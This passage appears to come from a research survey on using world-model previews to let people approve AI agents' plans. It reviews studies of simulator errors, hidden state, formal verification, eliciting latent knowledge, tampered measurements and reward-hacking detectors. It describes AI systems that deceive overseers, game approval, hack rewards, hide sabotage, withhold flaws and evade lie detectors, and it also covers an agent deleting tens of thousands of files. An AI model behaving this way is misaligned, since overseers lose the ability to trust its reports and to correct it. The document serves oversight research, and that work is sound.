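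Selection also changes what a preview can reveal. Suppose an agent has 100 plans, 10 of them bad, and its simulator shows the harm in nine of those 10. The agent discards the nine and proposes one of the other 91. Only about 1.1% of its proposals are now bad, but if the same simulator makes the preview, it will show no harm in any of the bad ones. In the earlier formula for when a preview helps, s has fallen from 0.9 to zero.

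With that formula's illustrative values, reviewers catch 45% of bad plans when they see no preview and 10% when the preview shows no problem. If the agent first filters its plans with the simulator, about 0.6 bad plans in every 100 proposals would go ahead when the reviewer sees no preview, and 1.0 when she does. Both figures are far lower than the 5.5 that would go ahead with no simulator. The whole benefit comes from the agent's private filtering, and showing the reviewer the same prediction reduces it. A preview from a second simulator with different weaknesses would be more useful to her.

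### A longer search and a worse plan

The calculation above assumes that errors stay the same size however much the agent searches. In practice they can grow until more searching makes the plan worse. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) studies planners that search for actions whose predicted result is closest to an image of the goal. The planner tries 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 best, and samples the next 300 near those. It normally repeats this for 30 rounds.

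In the Wall task, the agent has to pass through a door into another room. Tian and colleagues executed the current plan after every round to see whether it worked. The success rate reached 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted result kept improving. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

They also compared candidate plans within a round. After 10 rounds, on average, 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two plans carried over to their true costs. After 20 rounds, only 44% did. This percentage corresponds to the real share in the formula above.

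Not every planner had the problem. In seven of thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on 8% or fewer.

Much of the trouble on Wall came from an error in the training data. In the recorded frames, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions show it moving one. The world model therefore underestimated how far an action moves the agent, and the search chose actions that were too large. The usual accuracy check during training looked normal. After fine-tuning on corrected positions, the success rate rose to 82%.

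Tian and colleagues tried to recognise the failing plans from the predictions alone, with little success. On Wall, the predicted cost separated failing plans from working ones no better than chance. For all but one of the failing plans there, the predicted final state was as close to the training data as a real frame. A reviewer would have seen an ordinary picture of the agent at its goal. She might have noticed something odd earlier in the path, but nobody tested that.

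Their remedy looks at the predicted states and works out what the agent must have done to get from one to the next. If g is a small network that makes this estimate and s(aₜ) is the total of the planned actions in step t, the mismatch over H steps is

r = (1/H) Σₜ ‖g(ẑₜ, ẑₜ₊₁) − s(aₜ)‖²

The planner penalises plans with a large r. This raised success on Wall from 39% to 76% without retraining the world model, but did not significantly help the planners that rarely had the problem. A review screen could use the same idea. A separate program would describe what the agent appears to have done, using only the preview, and the screen would mark any difference from the plan.

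*CriticJEPA* (2026) argues in its subtitle that "World Models Are Better Critics Than Optimizers". Using the world model as a critic suits the office agent, whose language model can write a few sensible plans and use the world model only to check them.

### How errors add up over a rollout

A long preview accumulates mistakes even if the agent proposes only one plan. If each step is right with probability p and the errors are independent, a rollout of H steps is free of error with probability

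P = p^H

With p = 0.95 and 20 steps, the probability of an error-free rollout is about 0.36. It falls to a half after about 13 steps. For a 90% chance of an error-free rollout of 100 steps, the model would have to be about 99.9% accurate at each step.

If errors at different steps are not independent, the probability that every step is right is the product of each step's accuracy given that all the earlier steps were right. The average accuracy can then be a poor guide to it. Suppose a simulator is always right about routine plans and 90% accurate per step on unfamiliar ones. If half the plans are routine, its average accuracy per step is 95%, but 56% of the 20-step rollouts are free of error, and nearly all of those are routine.

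Differences in accuracy between the steps of one plan have the opposite effect. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as simulators of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players secretly write orders that are then carried out together. Given everyone's orders, the smaller fine-tuned model predicted the next board exactly in 24% of movement phases and 96% of the simpler phases. At those rates, it should get every step right in about 5% of sequences with two movement phases and three simpler ones. Applying the average accuracy of 67% to all five steps would give an estimate of 14%. In 500 five-step rollouts, the model's final board was right 5.6% of the time.

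A simulator's errors on different steps can also have a common cause. The coding agent that followed the junctions in September 2026 deleted 48,218 files in under two minutes, so agents' jobs can now involve far more than 20 operations. The deletions were nearly all alike, so a simulator would have been right or wrong about almost all of them together, depending on whether it recognised the junctions. The number of separate facts a plan depends on therefore matters more here than the number of steps. If the errors were independent, a simulator that was 99.99% accurate for each deletion would predict the whole job correctly less than 1% of the time.

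Errors can also compound. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) reports that robots in familiar tasks succeeded more than 90% of the time with up to ten control steps between observations, but failed at 25. If the risk of failure were the same at each step, a 90% success rate after ten steps would fall only to about 77% after 25 (0.9^2.5). The much steeper drop suggests that the predictions got worse the further they were from a real observation.

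### Plans that worked only in the model

Ni and colleagues also measured how often a plan that succeeds in a simulator succeeds in the real game. They used DipNet, a program trained to imitate human players, as both the agent and its opponents. From each of 500 starting positions, the agent played 10 phases inside a language model's simulation. It succeeded if it finished with at least as many supply centres (the territories players compete for) as it started with. The researchers then replayed its orders in the real game engine, where the opponents responded to the real board.

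In the table, each cell gives success inside the model and then in the engine.

| World model | Model receives only the agent's orders | Model receives everyone's orders |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | 83% → 41% | 56% → 51% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 83% → 42% | 56% → 51% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 61% → 38% | 18% → 34% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 84% → 40% | 41% → 41% |

The first column of results is the realistic one, since an agent rarely knows in advance what others will do. GPT-6-Sol's preview would have shown success for 84% of the plans, but only 40% of all the plans succeeded. At best, a preview that showed success would have been right about 48% of the time (39.8/83.6), assuming it showed success for every plan that worked.

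The agent succeeded 65% of the time when it played directly in the engine. Simulator error explains only part of the drop from there to about 40%. A replayed plan can't adapt to the board, and the engine ignores orders that have become illegal, so the success rate fell even when the fine-tuned models received everyone's orders.

DipNet plays as it normally would on whatever board the model predicts, rather than searching for the orders with the best simulated result, so the optimism in this test isn't the kind of exploitation seen in Doom. A more likely explanation is that the simulated opponents were too harmless. Without the other players' orders, no model predicted movement phases better than a simple rule that leaves all of those players' pieces where they are. Harmless opponents would make the simulations resemble the quiet room in Doom, although Ni and colleagues didn't measure how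 aggressive the simulated players were.

The selection effect appeared in another of their experiments. The agent proposed several sets of orders, and a fine-tuned model predicted the board after each. The agent then chose the set with the best predicted position. When the model received only the agent's orders, the predicted gain rose as the agent considered more sets, up to 32, but the actual gain did not. When the model also received the opponents' orders, considering more sets helped, and with ten sets the agent did nearly as well as if it had used the real engine to choose.

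Such a simulator can still be useful for training. Policies trained on 1,000 successful imagined games succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 47.5% for those trained on 1,000 real ones. Rahtz and colleagues likewise found that a simulator could be good enough to learn from but not good enough to vet an agent.

### Penalising disagreement between models

One common defence is to train several world models and distrust plans on which they disagree. In the form given by the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), M models make predictions fₘ with an average of μ, and their disagreement is

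u(s, a) = (1/M) Σₘ ‖fₘ(s, a) − μ(s, a)‖²

If three models predict that a deletion will free 30, 31 and 32 gigabytes, u is 0.67, but if the third model predicts 2 instead, u rises to about 181. The planner subtracts β·u from the plan's score, where β sets how heavily disagreement is penalized. Zidan and colleagues explain that strong disagreement suggests the models are working outside their training data.

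The evidence for this penalty is mixed. Tian and colleagues found that it raised success on Wall from 39% to 61%, a smaller gain than their own check achieved. *Knowing When to Stop Thinking* (2026) reports that penalties of some sizes helped in three tasks, but every penalty tested lowered average success in a fourth. In *Learning from World Feedback* (2026), a simulated robot that planned with three models together collided with obstacles in 38% of episodes, compared with 12% to 18% for robots that used single models, although the three models together predicted more accurately than one of the single models.

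An important weakness is that models trained in the same way make the same mistakes. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) found that only 0% to 28% of the error was independent between models that differed only in their random starting point. If q is the independent share of the error variance, averaging M models multiplies the variance by

1 − q + q/M

With q = 0.28 and three models, the typical error falls by only about 10%. Models that all learned from the mislabelled positions on Wall would all predict the same wrong distance, and the penalty can't detect an error they share. Combining models trained by different methods gave more independent errors and better plans in all six comparisons in that paper.

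If the planner has already avoided plans on which the models disagree, a review screen that shows the office manager their disagreements will have little to show for most plans, including those that all the models get wrong. The designers would do better to keep at least one model out of the planning and use it only for the preview.

### Looking ahead a few steps at a time

Another defence is to plan over a short horizon, act, observe the result and plan again. The robot in *Ego-Vision World Model for Humanoid Contact Planning* (2025) looks four steps ahead but executes only the first action before replanning. On Wall, agents that followed the released procedure, which stops each search after 10 rounds, succeeded 88% of the time after their second plan.

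Replanning works because the agent can recover from wrong predictions, not because it makes fewer of them. Suppose it predicts 20 steps in five blocks of four, starting each block from a real observation. At 95% accuracy per step, each block has an 81% chance of being free of errors, and all five together have only a 36% chance. But an error in one block no longer carries into later blocks, and the agent can correct its course.

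If the first action deletes the only copy of a file, the agent can't recover it. A reviewer who approves the first plan also hasn't approved the plans that replace it, and asking her again after every step would bring back the frequent prompts that a plan preview is supposed to reduce. Short horizons therefore suit a robot's small movements better than an office clean-up.

### Comparing prediction with observation

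The ARC-AGI-3 program checks its predictions against reality while the plan runs. The same check would have exposed the Doom agent's trick the first time a fireball kept coming after the simulator had predicted it would disappear. *EMPIRIC* (2026) describes a robot planner that attaches expected results to each skill, for example that two glued blocks will rise together. If the blocks separate, the robot stops and can then change the plan, gather more information or edit its simulator. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* describes a system that follows each plan for longer while its predictions hold and replans when they fail.

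Deciding which differences matter is difficult. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) warns that models that interpret camera images can change their answers sharply from one image to the next. A robot that stopped at every difference might replan constantly. The paper's system reacts to an unexpected observation only if it persists and the model is confident in it, with a separate trigger for unsafe actions. This avoids false alarms, but waiting for a second observation can be harmful if the first one was right.

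Correcting the simulator after a prediction error has a similar trade-off. In *Counterfactual World Models* (2026), an agent adds its last observed error to its next prediction. This helped when a fault persisted, but it lowered success under the more lenient definitions of reaching the goal when each disturbance was new, because the last error did not predict the next one well.

These checks come after an action, so they protect best when early actions are easy to undo. The office agent could rename mirror_old instead of deleting it, then wait until the finance report has run on Friday. If the report fails, the agent can restore the name in a second and tell the manager what its preview missed.

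## Identical screens with different outcomes: what the simulator was never told

The Doom simulator broke the game's rules, which a better model could have learned. But even a simulator that has learned every rule can predict the wrong outcome if the screen it starts from leaves out a fact that affects that outcome.

Suppose the office agent has tried to copy the 2023 reports to the archive drive, which required confirming the copy in a pop-up window, and now plans to delete the originals. If the agent pressed "Cancel" by mistake, no other copy exists, but the shared folder looks the same either way once the window has closed. A simulator given only this screen and the action "delete the reports" doesn't have enough information to predict whether the deletion is harmless.

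*The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) calls this problem *state aliasing*. It occurs when two histories, h and h′, lead to the same visible screen O, but at least one action a would have different results:

O(h) = O(h′), but P(next screen | h, a) ≠ P(next screen | h′, a)

Researchers in reinforcement learning have studied this kind of ambiguity since the early 1990s. The new paper measures it in models that predict phone screens.

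### One search box, two results

The paper's benchmark, StateAliasBench, contains 800 pairs of situations from real Android apps. In one pair, a program starts to move a file into another folder in the phone's file manager, then confirms the move in branch A and cancels it in branch B. Both branches then open the search page for the destination folder, with the search box empty. The two screens are identical, and the next action in both is to type the file's name. The search finds the file only in branch A.

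In another pair, the program copies different text in each branch and then opens the same blank document. The page doesn't show which text "Paste" will insert. In other pairs, the hidden fact is the order of songs in a playlist or the time left on a timer. There are 200 pairs for each of the four kinds of hidden fact.

The researchers ran both branches of every pair in the real apps and read the hidden fact from the phone's system, not from the screen. They kept a pair only if the hidden facts differed and the same action led to different results. They also compared fingerprints of the complete requests each world model would receive for the two branches, and these matched in all 800 pairs. To rule out chance differences between runs, they replayed one pair from each of the benchmark's 25 templates three times. All 150 runs gave the expected result.

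They tested two models, Code2World-8B and gWorld-8B, which predict the next screen by writing its HTML. A program displayed each predicted page in a browser and checked the visible text by fixed rules. A pair counted as correct only if the model got both branches right. Each table cell gives the share of correct pairs, first for Code2World and then for gWorld.

| What the model received | Files | Clipboard | Lists | Timers |
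|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen and action | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| The same, with the full history | 2%, 14% | 51%, 46% | 0%, 1.5% | 0%, 0% |
| The same, with the state recovered from the history | 80%, 84% | 85%, 84% | 71.5%, 68% | 81%, 86.5% |
| The same, with the true state | 85%, 93% | 100%, 98% | 84%, 84.5% | 95%, 100% |

The zeros in the top row follow almost entirely from the design. A model that returns one page for one request can match at most one of two different results, so it can't get more than half of the individual branches right. On the file pairs, gWorld got 42% of branches right, so it usually predicted one of the two possible results, and someone who saw only that prediction would have had little reason to doubt it. On the clipboard pairs, both models scored zero even on individual branches, because the pasted text could have been anything.

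The history contained the missing fact, but the models used it poorly. Code2World got 12% of individual file predictions right with the history and 29% without it. A person reading the agent's full log might have the same trouble, since the cancelled move is one step among many.

### How much of the repair is prediction

A small language model was trained on 2,538 examples to recover the hidden state. It reads the history and writes a short record, such as whether the file exists in each folder. This record was exactly right in 89% of branches. The world models stayed unchanged.

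The repair is impressive, but the world model does only part of the predicting. A fixed program first works out what the recovered state implies for the next action, for instance that the search will find the file. The world model then draws a page to match. The high scores in the table therefore show that the models can draw the right page when given the relevant fact, but they are weaker evidence that the models can predict the outcome themselves.

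The small model also receives an instruction specifying which kind of fact to recover. In the office, somebody would have to know that links matter before asking it to look for them. Even then, it could recover only facts that left a trace in the agent's history. If a colleague created the link in mirror_old two years ago, it would not appear in today's session.

The benefit was small in ordinary phone tasks. On AndroidWorld, GPT-5.4 completed 58.6% of tasks with Code2World alone and 60.3% with the recovered state as well. Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 44.8% to 47.4%, completing three more tasks and failing none that it had completed before. The paper also reports relative gains of 66% and 75%, but it calculates them against the few points that the world model alone had added. AndroidWorld was not built to test hidden state, so small gains there don't mean that the problem is rare in an office.

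### Why a sharper picture doesn't help

An image model with perfect resolution would draw the search page more clearly and still not know whether the file had moved. Suppose that, among all the times this screen appears, the file has moved in a share r of them. The best forecast anyone can make from the screen gives the two results probabilities of r and 1 − r. Its average log loss, which is larger the less probability a forecast gave to what actually happened, is

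−r·log₂ r − (1 − r)·log₂(1 − r)

This is 1 bit when r = 0.5 and about 0.47 bits when r = 0.9. A larger network or a better renderer can bring a poor model down to this level, but going lower requires more information, such as the history or a direct look at the destination folder.

The reviewer sees the same screen as the simulator and gets no warning that the preview is a guess. A results page that lists the file and one that finds nothing both look ordinary, so a wrong preview doesn't arouse suspicion the way a garbled image would. If the office manager's preview shows the 2023 reports safely in the archive, she would have to think to ask whether the copy finished, because nothing on the screen indicates that it might not have.

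Video has the same gap, because a camera doesn't record weight or friction. A steel jug looks the same in a photograph whether it is full or empty. From that photograph, a video model might generate a smooth clip of a robot lifting the jug with two fingers. The clip is plausible if the jug is empty and physically wrong if it is full, and people rating it by eye can't tell whether it is correct. The annotators who rated Chen and colleagues' generated videos for plausible motion judged only how the motion looked. To measure physical correctness, experimenters would have to carry out the same action from the same starting scene and compare the result with the video.

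### Several futures, a probability or "unknown"

Some outcomes remain uncertain even when the simulator has every available fact. For example, nobody can look up whether tomorrow's flight will be late or how a colleague will answer an email. A preview that renders only one future does not show the other possible outcomes, whether the uncertainty comes from a hidden fact or from chance.

If the preview shows several futures, the reviewer can see what could go wrong. The office manager might see one archive with the reports in it and another without them, and realise that she should check. However, showing two outcomes side by side can make them look equally likely when one is far more likely. More rollouts won't help if the simulator always predicts that copies finish.

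A probability lets her weigh the risk if the number is right and the label names the event it refers to, as in the flight example. When nobody has a sound basis for a number, "unknown" is more honest. That label should also name the missing fact, because she would soon ignore a general warning that appeared on every preview.

For a hidden fact that someone can look up, the best response is usually to look. Let q be the probability that the copy is missing, L the time needed to replace the reports, and c the time needed to open the archive and check. Checking before the deletion is worthwhile if

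q·L > c

If replacing the reports takes ten hours and checking takes one minute, the agent should check whenever q is above 1/600, or about 0.17%. With a threshold that low, the exact probability hardly matters, so an agent that can open the archive itself shouldn't ask the manager to estimate it.

There is no such check for a flight delay, so the traveller depends on the quality of the probability estimate. A forecaster is *calibrated* if events it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. But a calibrated model can still be of little use to a reviewer, as would be the case in StateAliasBench if a model always gave each of the two results a 50% chance. The benchmark can't measure how well its models estimate uncertainty, because each prediction is a single page.

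The Diplomacy experiments by Ni and colleagues allow a rough comparison of simulated and actual success rates, which would be about equal if the simulator were calibrated. The fine-tuned models were far too optimistic when they received only the agent's own orders, and much closer to the actual rate when they also received the other players' orders, which are normally hidden. Much of their overconfidence evidently came from missing information. With the added orders, GPT-6-Luna went from too optimistic to too pessimistic. Even when the overall rates match, the predicted probability for any one plan may be wrong.

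Calibration is difficult to check for rare harms. An office would need about 300 deletions in a row without harm to rule out a risk above 1% with 95% confidence (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), and that bound applies to the next deletion only if it resembles those 300. A good record on ordinary tasks also offers little protection against an attacker. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers can make text world models predict wrongly.

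There is even less evidence on what reviewers would do with these labels. None of the approval experiments described earlier showed a probability beside a predicted outcome. People decline to judge when an interface lets them, as the two raters in the driving study by Kazantzidis and colleagues often did, but a manager who refuses to approve a plan still needs to free space on the full drive.

### Guaranteed safe AI

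When a simulator relies on unstated assumptions, one remedy is to write them down and prove that a plan is acceptable under all of them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of methods that do this by combining a world model, a *safety specification* and a *verifier*. The specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and the verifier is a program that produces a proof or a bound on the probability of breaking the specification. People can inspect the proof without having to trust the AI that wrote the plan.

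The proposal distinguishes uncertainty that someone can express as a probability from *Knightian* uncertainty, where nobody has a good basis for one. In the second case, the world model can list a set of possibilities without weighting them, and the verifier has to check every one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this treatment for human behaviour, which is too complex to model both accurately and transparently, but it suits hidden facts just as well. Let Z be the set of hidden states that could lie behind the current screen. A plan passes if

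Pr(unacceptable outcome | screen, z, plan) ≤ δ for every z in Z

where δ is the largest acceptable risk. For the reports, Z contains "the copy finished" and "the copy failed". The plan "delete the originals" breaks the specification in the second case, so the verifier rejects it however unlikely that case is. The plan "open the archive, confirm that the reports are there, then delete the originals" passes in both.

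An ordinary plan preview offers weak assurance by the standards of this proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety they would provide if they worked. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, and a model of causes and effects that human experts have fully audited is at level 3. They rank specifications from level 0 to level 7, and intuitive judgements by a pool of people are also at level 1. The office manager looking at a generated screen combines a level 1 world model with a level 1 specification.

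### Does the model match the world?

The main objection is that a proof about a world model is only as good as the model. If Z omits the possibility that mirror_old contains a link, the verifier can correctly prove that the deletion is safe, and the finance team will still lose its spreadsheets. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* points out that reality is "not just complicated; it's also partially unknown". In its smaller example, a proof that treats a computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers can be valid but irrelevant to the program that runs.

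The essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* questions some of the stronger claims for formal safety proofs, including guarantees about the behaviour of drones and DNA synthesis machines. It argues for scepticism because no technology in everyday use has such a proof. For example, no one has proved that today's drones can't crash. A commenter replied that engineers can design new systems to make proofs feasible, and that physicists already have a complete formal account of the laws governing everyday matter.

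The point about design is good, but the appeal to physics doesn't solve the problem of hidden state. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that a perfect model of physics isn't enough, because safety also depends on the starting conditions. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. Similarly, complete knowledge of how a file system works isn't enough to determine which files a particular one contains.

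Dalrymple and colleagues give several answers to the broader objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that a world model can include uncertainty about itself, which weakens the guarantee. In their simple example, the model has a small chance of being wrong at each step, so the guarantee weakens as the plan gets longer, just as an error-free rollout becomes less likely. The calculation is sound, but someone still has to establish the chance of error for the folder in question, which is again a calibration problem.

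They also argue that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI would need accurate predictions to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably. That may be true of an AI that seizes control through careful planning, but it doesn't apply to accidents, since an agent doesn't need an accurate model of a folder to delete it by mistake.

Their most persuasive reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. A reviewer who approves a generated picture of a tidy folder also assumes that no links lead out of it, though nobody has written that down. This is a reason to state the assumptions, but stating them doesn't make them true. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to research on learning world models whose error can be measured, which would address the objection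 more directly if the measurement covered the situation at hand.

### Where the work stands in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme in this area called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led at first. ARIA originally planned to pay for specialised AI systems that could use the programme's mathematical tools. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the agency cancelled that part because general AI models were improving faster than Dalrymple had expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway.

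ARIA moved £18 million to open-source tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs, according to *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan that Ammann wrote as the programme's director in May 2026. The programme had also aimed to build international agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers", but Ammann now considers timely agreement less likely. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and the programme ends in late 2027.

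An earlier US programme showed that the approach can work for software. Its formally verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter. The effort of writing proofs has historically grown too quickly for large systems, but Ammann expects AI to reduce it.

In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple says the programme aims to get useful work from an AI that nobody has proved safe. The AI works inside a container and produces, for example, software with a proof that it meets certain criteria. People release the software only after checking the proof. This is easier than predicting an agent's effects on an unfamiliar office, because engineers can specify much of what a program should do. The programme also plans to cover power grids and medical devices,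 where the model again has to match physical equipment.

Ammann writes that as AI does more of the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. Her programme is therefore also funding tools that show people hidden assumptions and counterexamples, and monitors that compare the model with new observations while a system runs. An approval screen built this way would show the office manager a short list of assumptions beside the predicted folder: the copy of the 2023 reports finished, no link in mirror_old leads outside it, and no other program reads the files due for deletion. The manager or the agent could check each item in a minute or two. The list would help only if a person or program had included the item about links.

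## The diamond vault: an accurate preview of a misleading camera view

The phone simulators in StateAliasBench lacked the fact that decided the outcome. But a world model can have that fact, use it to predict correctly, and still leave it out of the preview. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes this problem with a thought experiment about a diamond.

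### The vault, step by step

The diamond is in a vault with too many sensors and moving parts for its owner to operate, so an AI system operates them for her.

1. A world model receives the camera's recent footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow.
2. People rate predicted videos by whether the diamond looks safe, and a reward model learns to imitate their ratings.
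3. A search program tries many sequences of actions and selects the one whose predicted video has the highest rating.
4. The vault carries out that sequence.

The owner can understand a simple plan, such as locking a door when someone approaches, but she has to rely on the predicted video to judge a complicated one. Suppose the search finds a plan that puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera while a thief takes the real one. The world model correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond on its pedestal. The owner sees what looks like a safe diamond and approves the plan.

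Unlike the Doom simulator, which predicted things that could not happen, this one gets every pixel right. As with the identical phone screens, a more accurate picture wouldn't help the owner, because the footage looks the same whether the camera is filming the diamond or the photograph. This means s is zero for such plans in the earlier formula for when a preview helps, however good the simulator is.

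The same could happen with the shared folder if the preview is a list of file names. Suppose a plan replaces each of the finance team's spreadsheets with an empty file of the same name. The predicted list would be correct, and the office manager would see every spreadsheet still listed. But if the world model also correctly predicts how much space the plan frees, it must represent the spreadsheets as empty, so it contains the information she needs even though the preview doesn't show it.

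### Asking the model

Christiano and colleagues call such information *latent knowledge*. To predict the footage correctly, the vault's world model must account for the photograph somewhere in its calculations. The researchers therefore consider adding a second output, the *reporter*, that uses the same calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, the owner can reject the plan without understanding how the trick works.

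The reporter is difficult to train because people have to supply the right answers, and they can do so reliably only when they can tell what happened. At least two kinds of reporter would learn to give those answers. A *direct translator* reports where the diamond is according to the model's calculations. A *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from the video and the actions.

| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
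|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a photograph | No | Yes |

The training examples come only from cases like the first two rows, where both reporters are right, so their scores can't be used to tell which one the training has produced. Mistakes in people's answers tip the training towards the human simulator. If 20 of 1,000 training answers are wrong, a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000 and a perfect direct translator matches only 980. This can happen without either reporter intending to deceive, because the training rewards the human simulator for giving the answers people give.

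One proposed solution uses the order of the world model's computation. The model has to predict that the thief takes the diamond before it can predict what the camera shows afterwards. A direct translator could answer as soon as the theft is predicted, while a human simulator would need the finished video. Training could therefore penalise a reporter for relying on results computed late.

Christiano and colleagues then describe a case in which this idea fails. A competent thief tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond later, and only if nobody will notice. Once the tampering is complete, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the thief will take it. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as it can predict what people will believe finishes earlier than an honest one, so the penalty favours the wrong reporter.

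They reject any method if they can describe a plausible way it could fail, even an unlikely one. Their counterexample therefore shows that the penalty offers no guarantee, not that it would fail in most real systems. In 2021 they were optimistic that within a year they would either make significant progress or clearly understand why the problem is hard. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up from the Alignment Research Center, describes an approach that looks inside the predictor for the difference between cases where the diamond really stays and cases where someone tampers with the cameras.

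### Detecting tampered measurements

In an early set of experiments, described in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) represented the vault with short, generated Python programs. Each program starts with a diamond in a list called a vault. A "robber" and a "protector" take several actions, and three measurements then check how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault. In one example, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and altered code makes the vault report the right shine and print the right word, so all three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone.

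Roger and colleagues trained language models to predict the measurements, then tried to use the models' internal calculations to separate real successes from fake ones. They had true answers only for simple programs without tampering. In one method, they trained a small classifier, called a *probe*, to recognise cases where the measurements contradicted each other, hoping it would also recognise tampering that had falsified all three.

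Four methods beat the simple alternatives on the diamond programs. It is unclear how good they were, because none came close to a classifier trained on the true answers according to the paper's text, but all four did according to its summary table. A second dataset, which was more like reviewing plans, contained stories in which an AI has to reach a profit target and sometimes forges a bank's website instead. The probe for contradictions did best there, but still far worse than the classifier trained on the true answers, which was nearly perfect. In a third dataset, about whether code was correct, no method closed much of the gap to such a classifier.

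Recent detectors score well on a related task, recognising when an agent got its reward by cheating. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case of cheating gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest case, so random guessing scores 0.5. In *RH-Detect* (2026), the best language model scored 0.962 and the weakest 0.817. The four stronger detectors were nearly perfect on reward tampering, the category closest to the vault. They did worst on a small group of cases where the agent exploited a flaw in its environment.

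*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a simple, much cheaper probe that scored 0.947 on 690 test runs, close to the best of these scores but on different data. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, it caught 83% of the cheating ones, while language-model judges with comparable information caught about 62%. But if only 1 run in 100 involved cheating, the probe would raise about six false alarms at that threshold for each cheat it caught. It also received the agent's full reasoning, its commands and their outputs, far more than the vault's owner sees.

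People given full records did much worse on a harder task. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors had 90 minutes to judge whether an AI had sabotaged a research project, and their AUROC was 0.59. At one threshold, they caught 51% of the sabotage and wrongly suspected 31% of the honest work. At a lower threshold, they caught 82% but wrongly suspected 73%. The tasks differ, so the results don't show that programs are better than people at the same job, but they do suggest that giving a reviewer the whole record is a poor defence against an agent that hides what it is doing.

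None of these results solves the problem of latent knowledge, because a detector can recognise familiar forms of cheating without learning what the model has worked out. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly, using a language model trained to look for security flaws in code and withhold the ones its overseer would probably miss. On the test set, the original model found 71% of the hard flaws, while the weaker model standing in for the overseer found about 8%. The trained model reports easy flaws and conceals hard ones, much as a human simulator answers easy questions correctly and hard ones wrongly.

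Finke and colleagues argue that earlier test models revealed their secrets too easily, sometimes after a few more prompts, so questioning them successfully was weak evidence that a method would work on a more capable model. Their own model was substantially more resistant. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a method for reading withheld knowledge from a model's internal activity, but it also describes a model that learned during training to evade the method. The paper recommends using the method's results as one signal among several.

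### Training a planner on approval

The vault's search program looks for plans that people will approve. Training an agent with the reviewer's approval as its reward can have a similar effect, even if the agent does no explicit search.

In the earlier formula's illustrative values, reviewers catch 80% of bad plans when the preview shows the harm and 10% when it doesn't. If each approval earns a reward of 1, a harmful plan earns 0.2 on average when its harm is visible and 0.9 when it is hidden. Training therefore strengthens habits that keep harm out of the preview, such as postponing it until after the preview ends. Over time, s falls, even if the simulator and the reviewer stay the same.

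Companies have already encountered a mild form of this problem. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a language model to score well on a reward model, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how people's preferences between answers can push the language model towards flattery.

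More worryingly, the model may get better at making wrong answers look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by comparing models before and after RLHF. In the study, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer about a long story, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. The study used two different reward models for the stories.

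| Task and reward model | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests as the reward | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved, and *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points for the general reward model. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test the students wrote, much as the altered vault passes all three measurements.

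A probe that detected planted faults in another model, with an AUROC of 0.993, did little better than guessing on these outputs. A probe's success at catching planted deception may therefore poorly predict how well it catches errors that approval training makes more persuasive.

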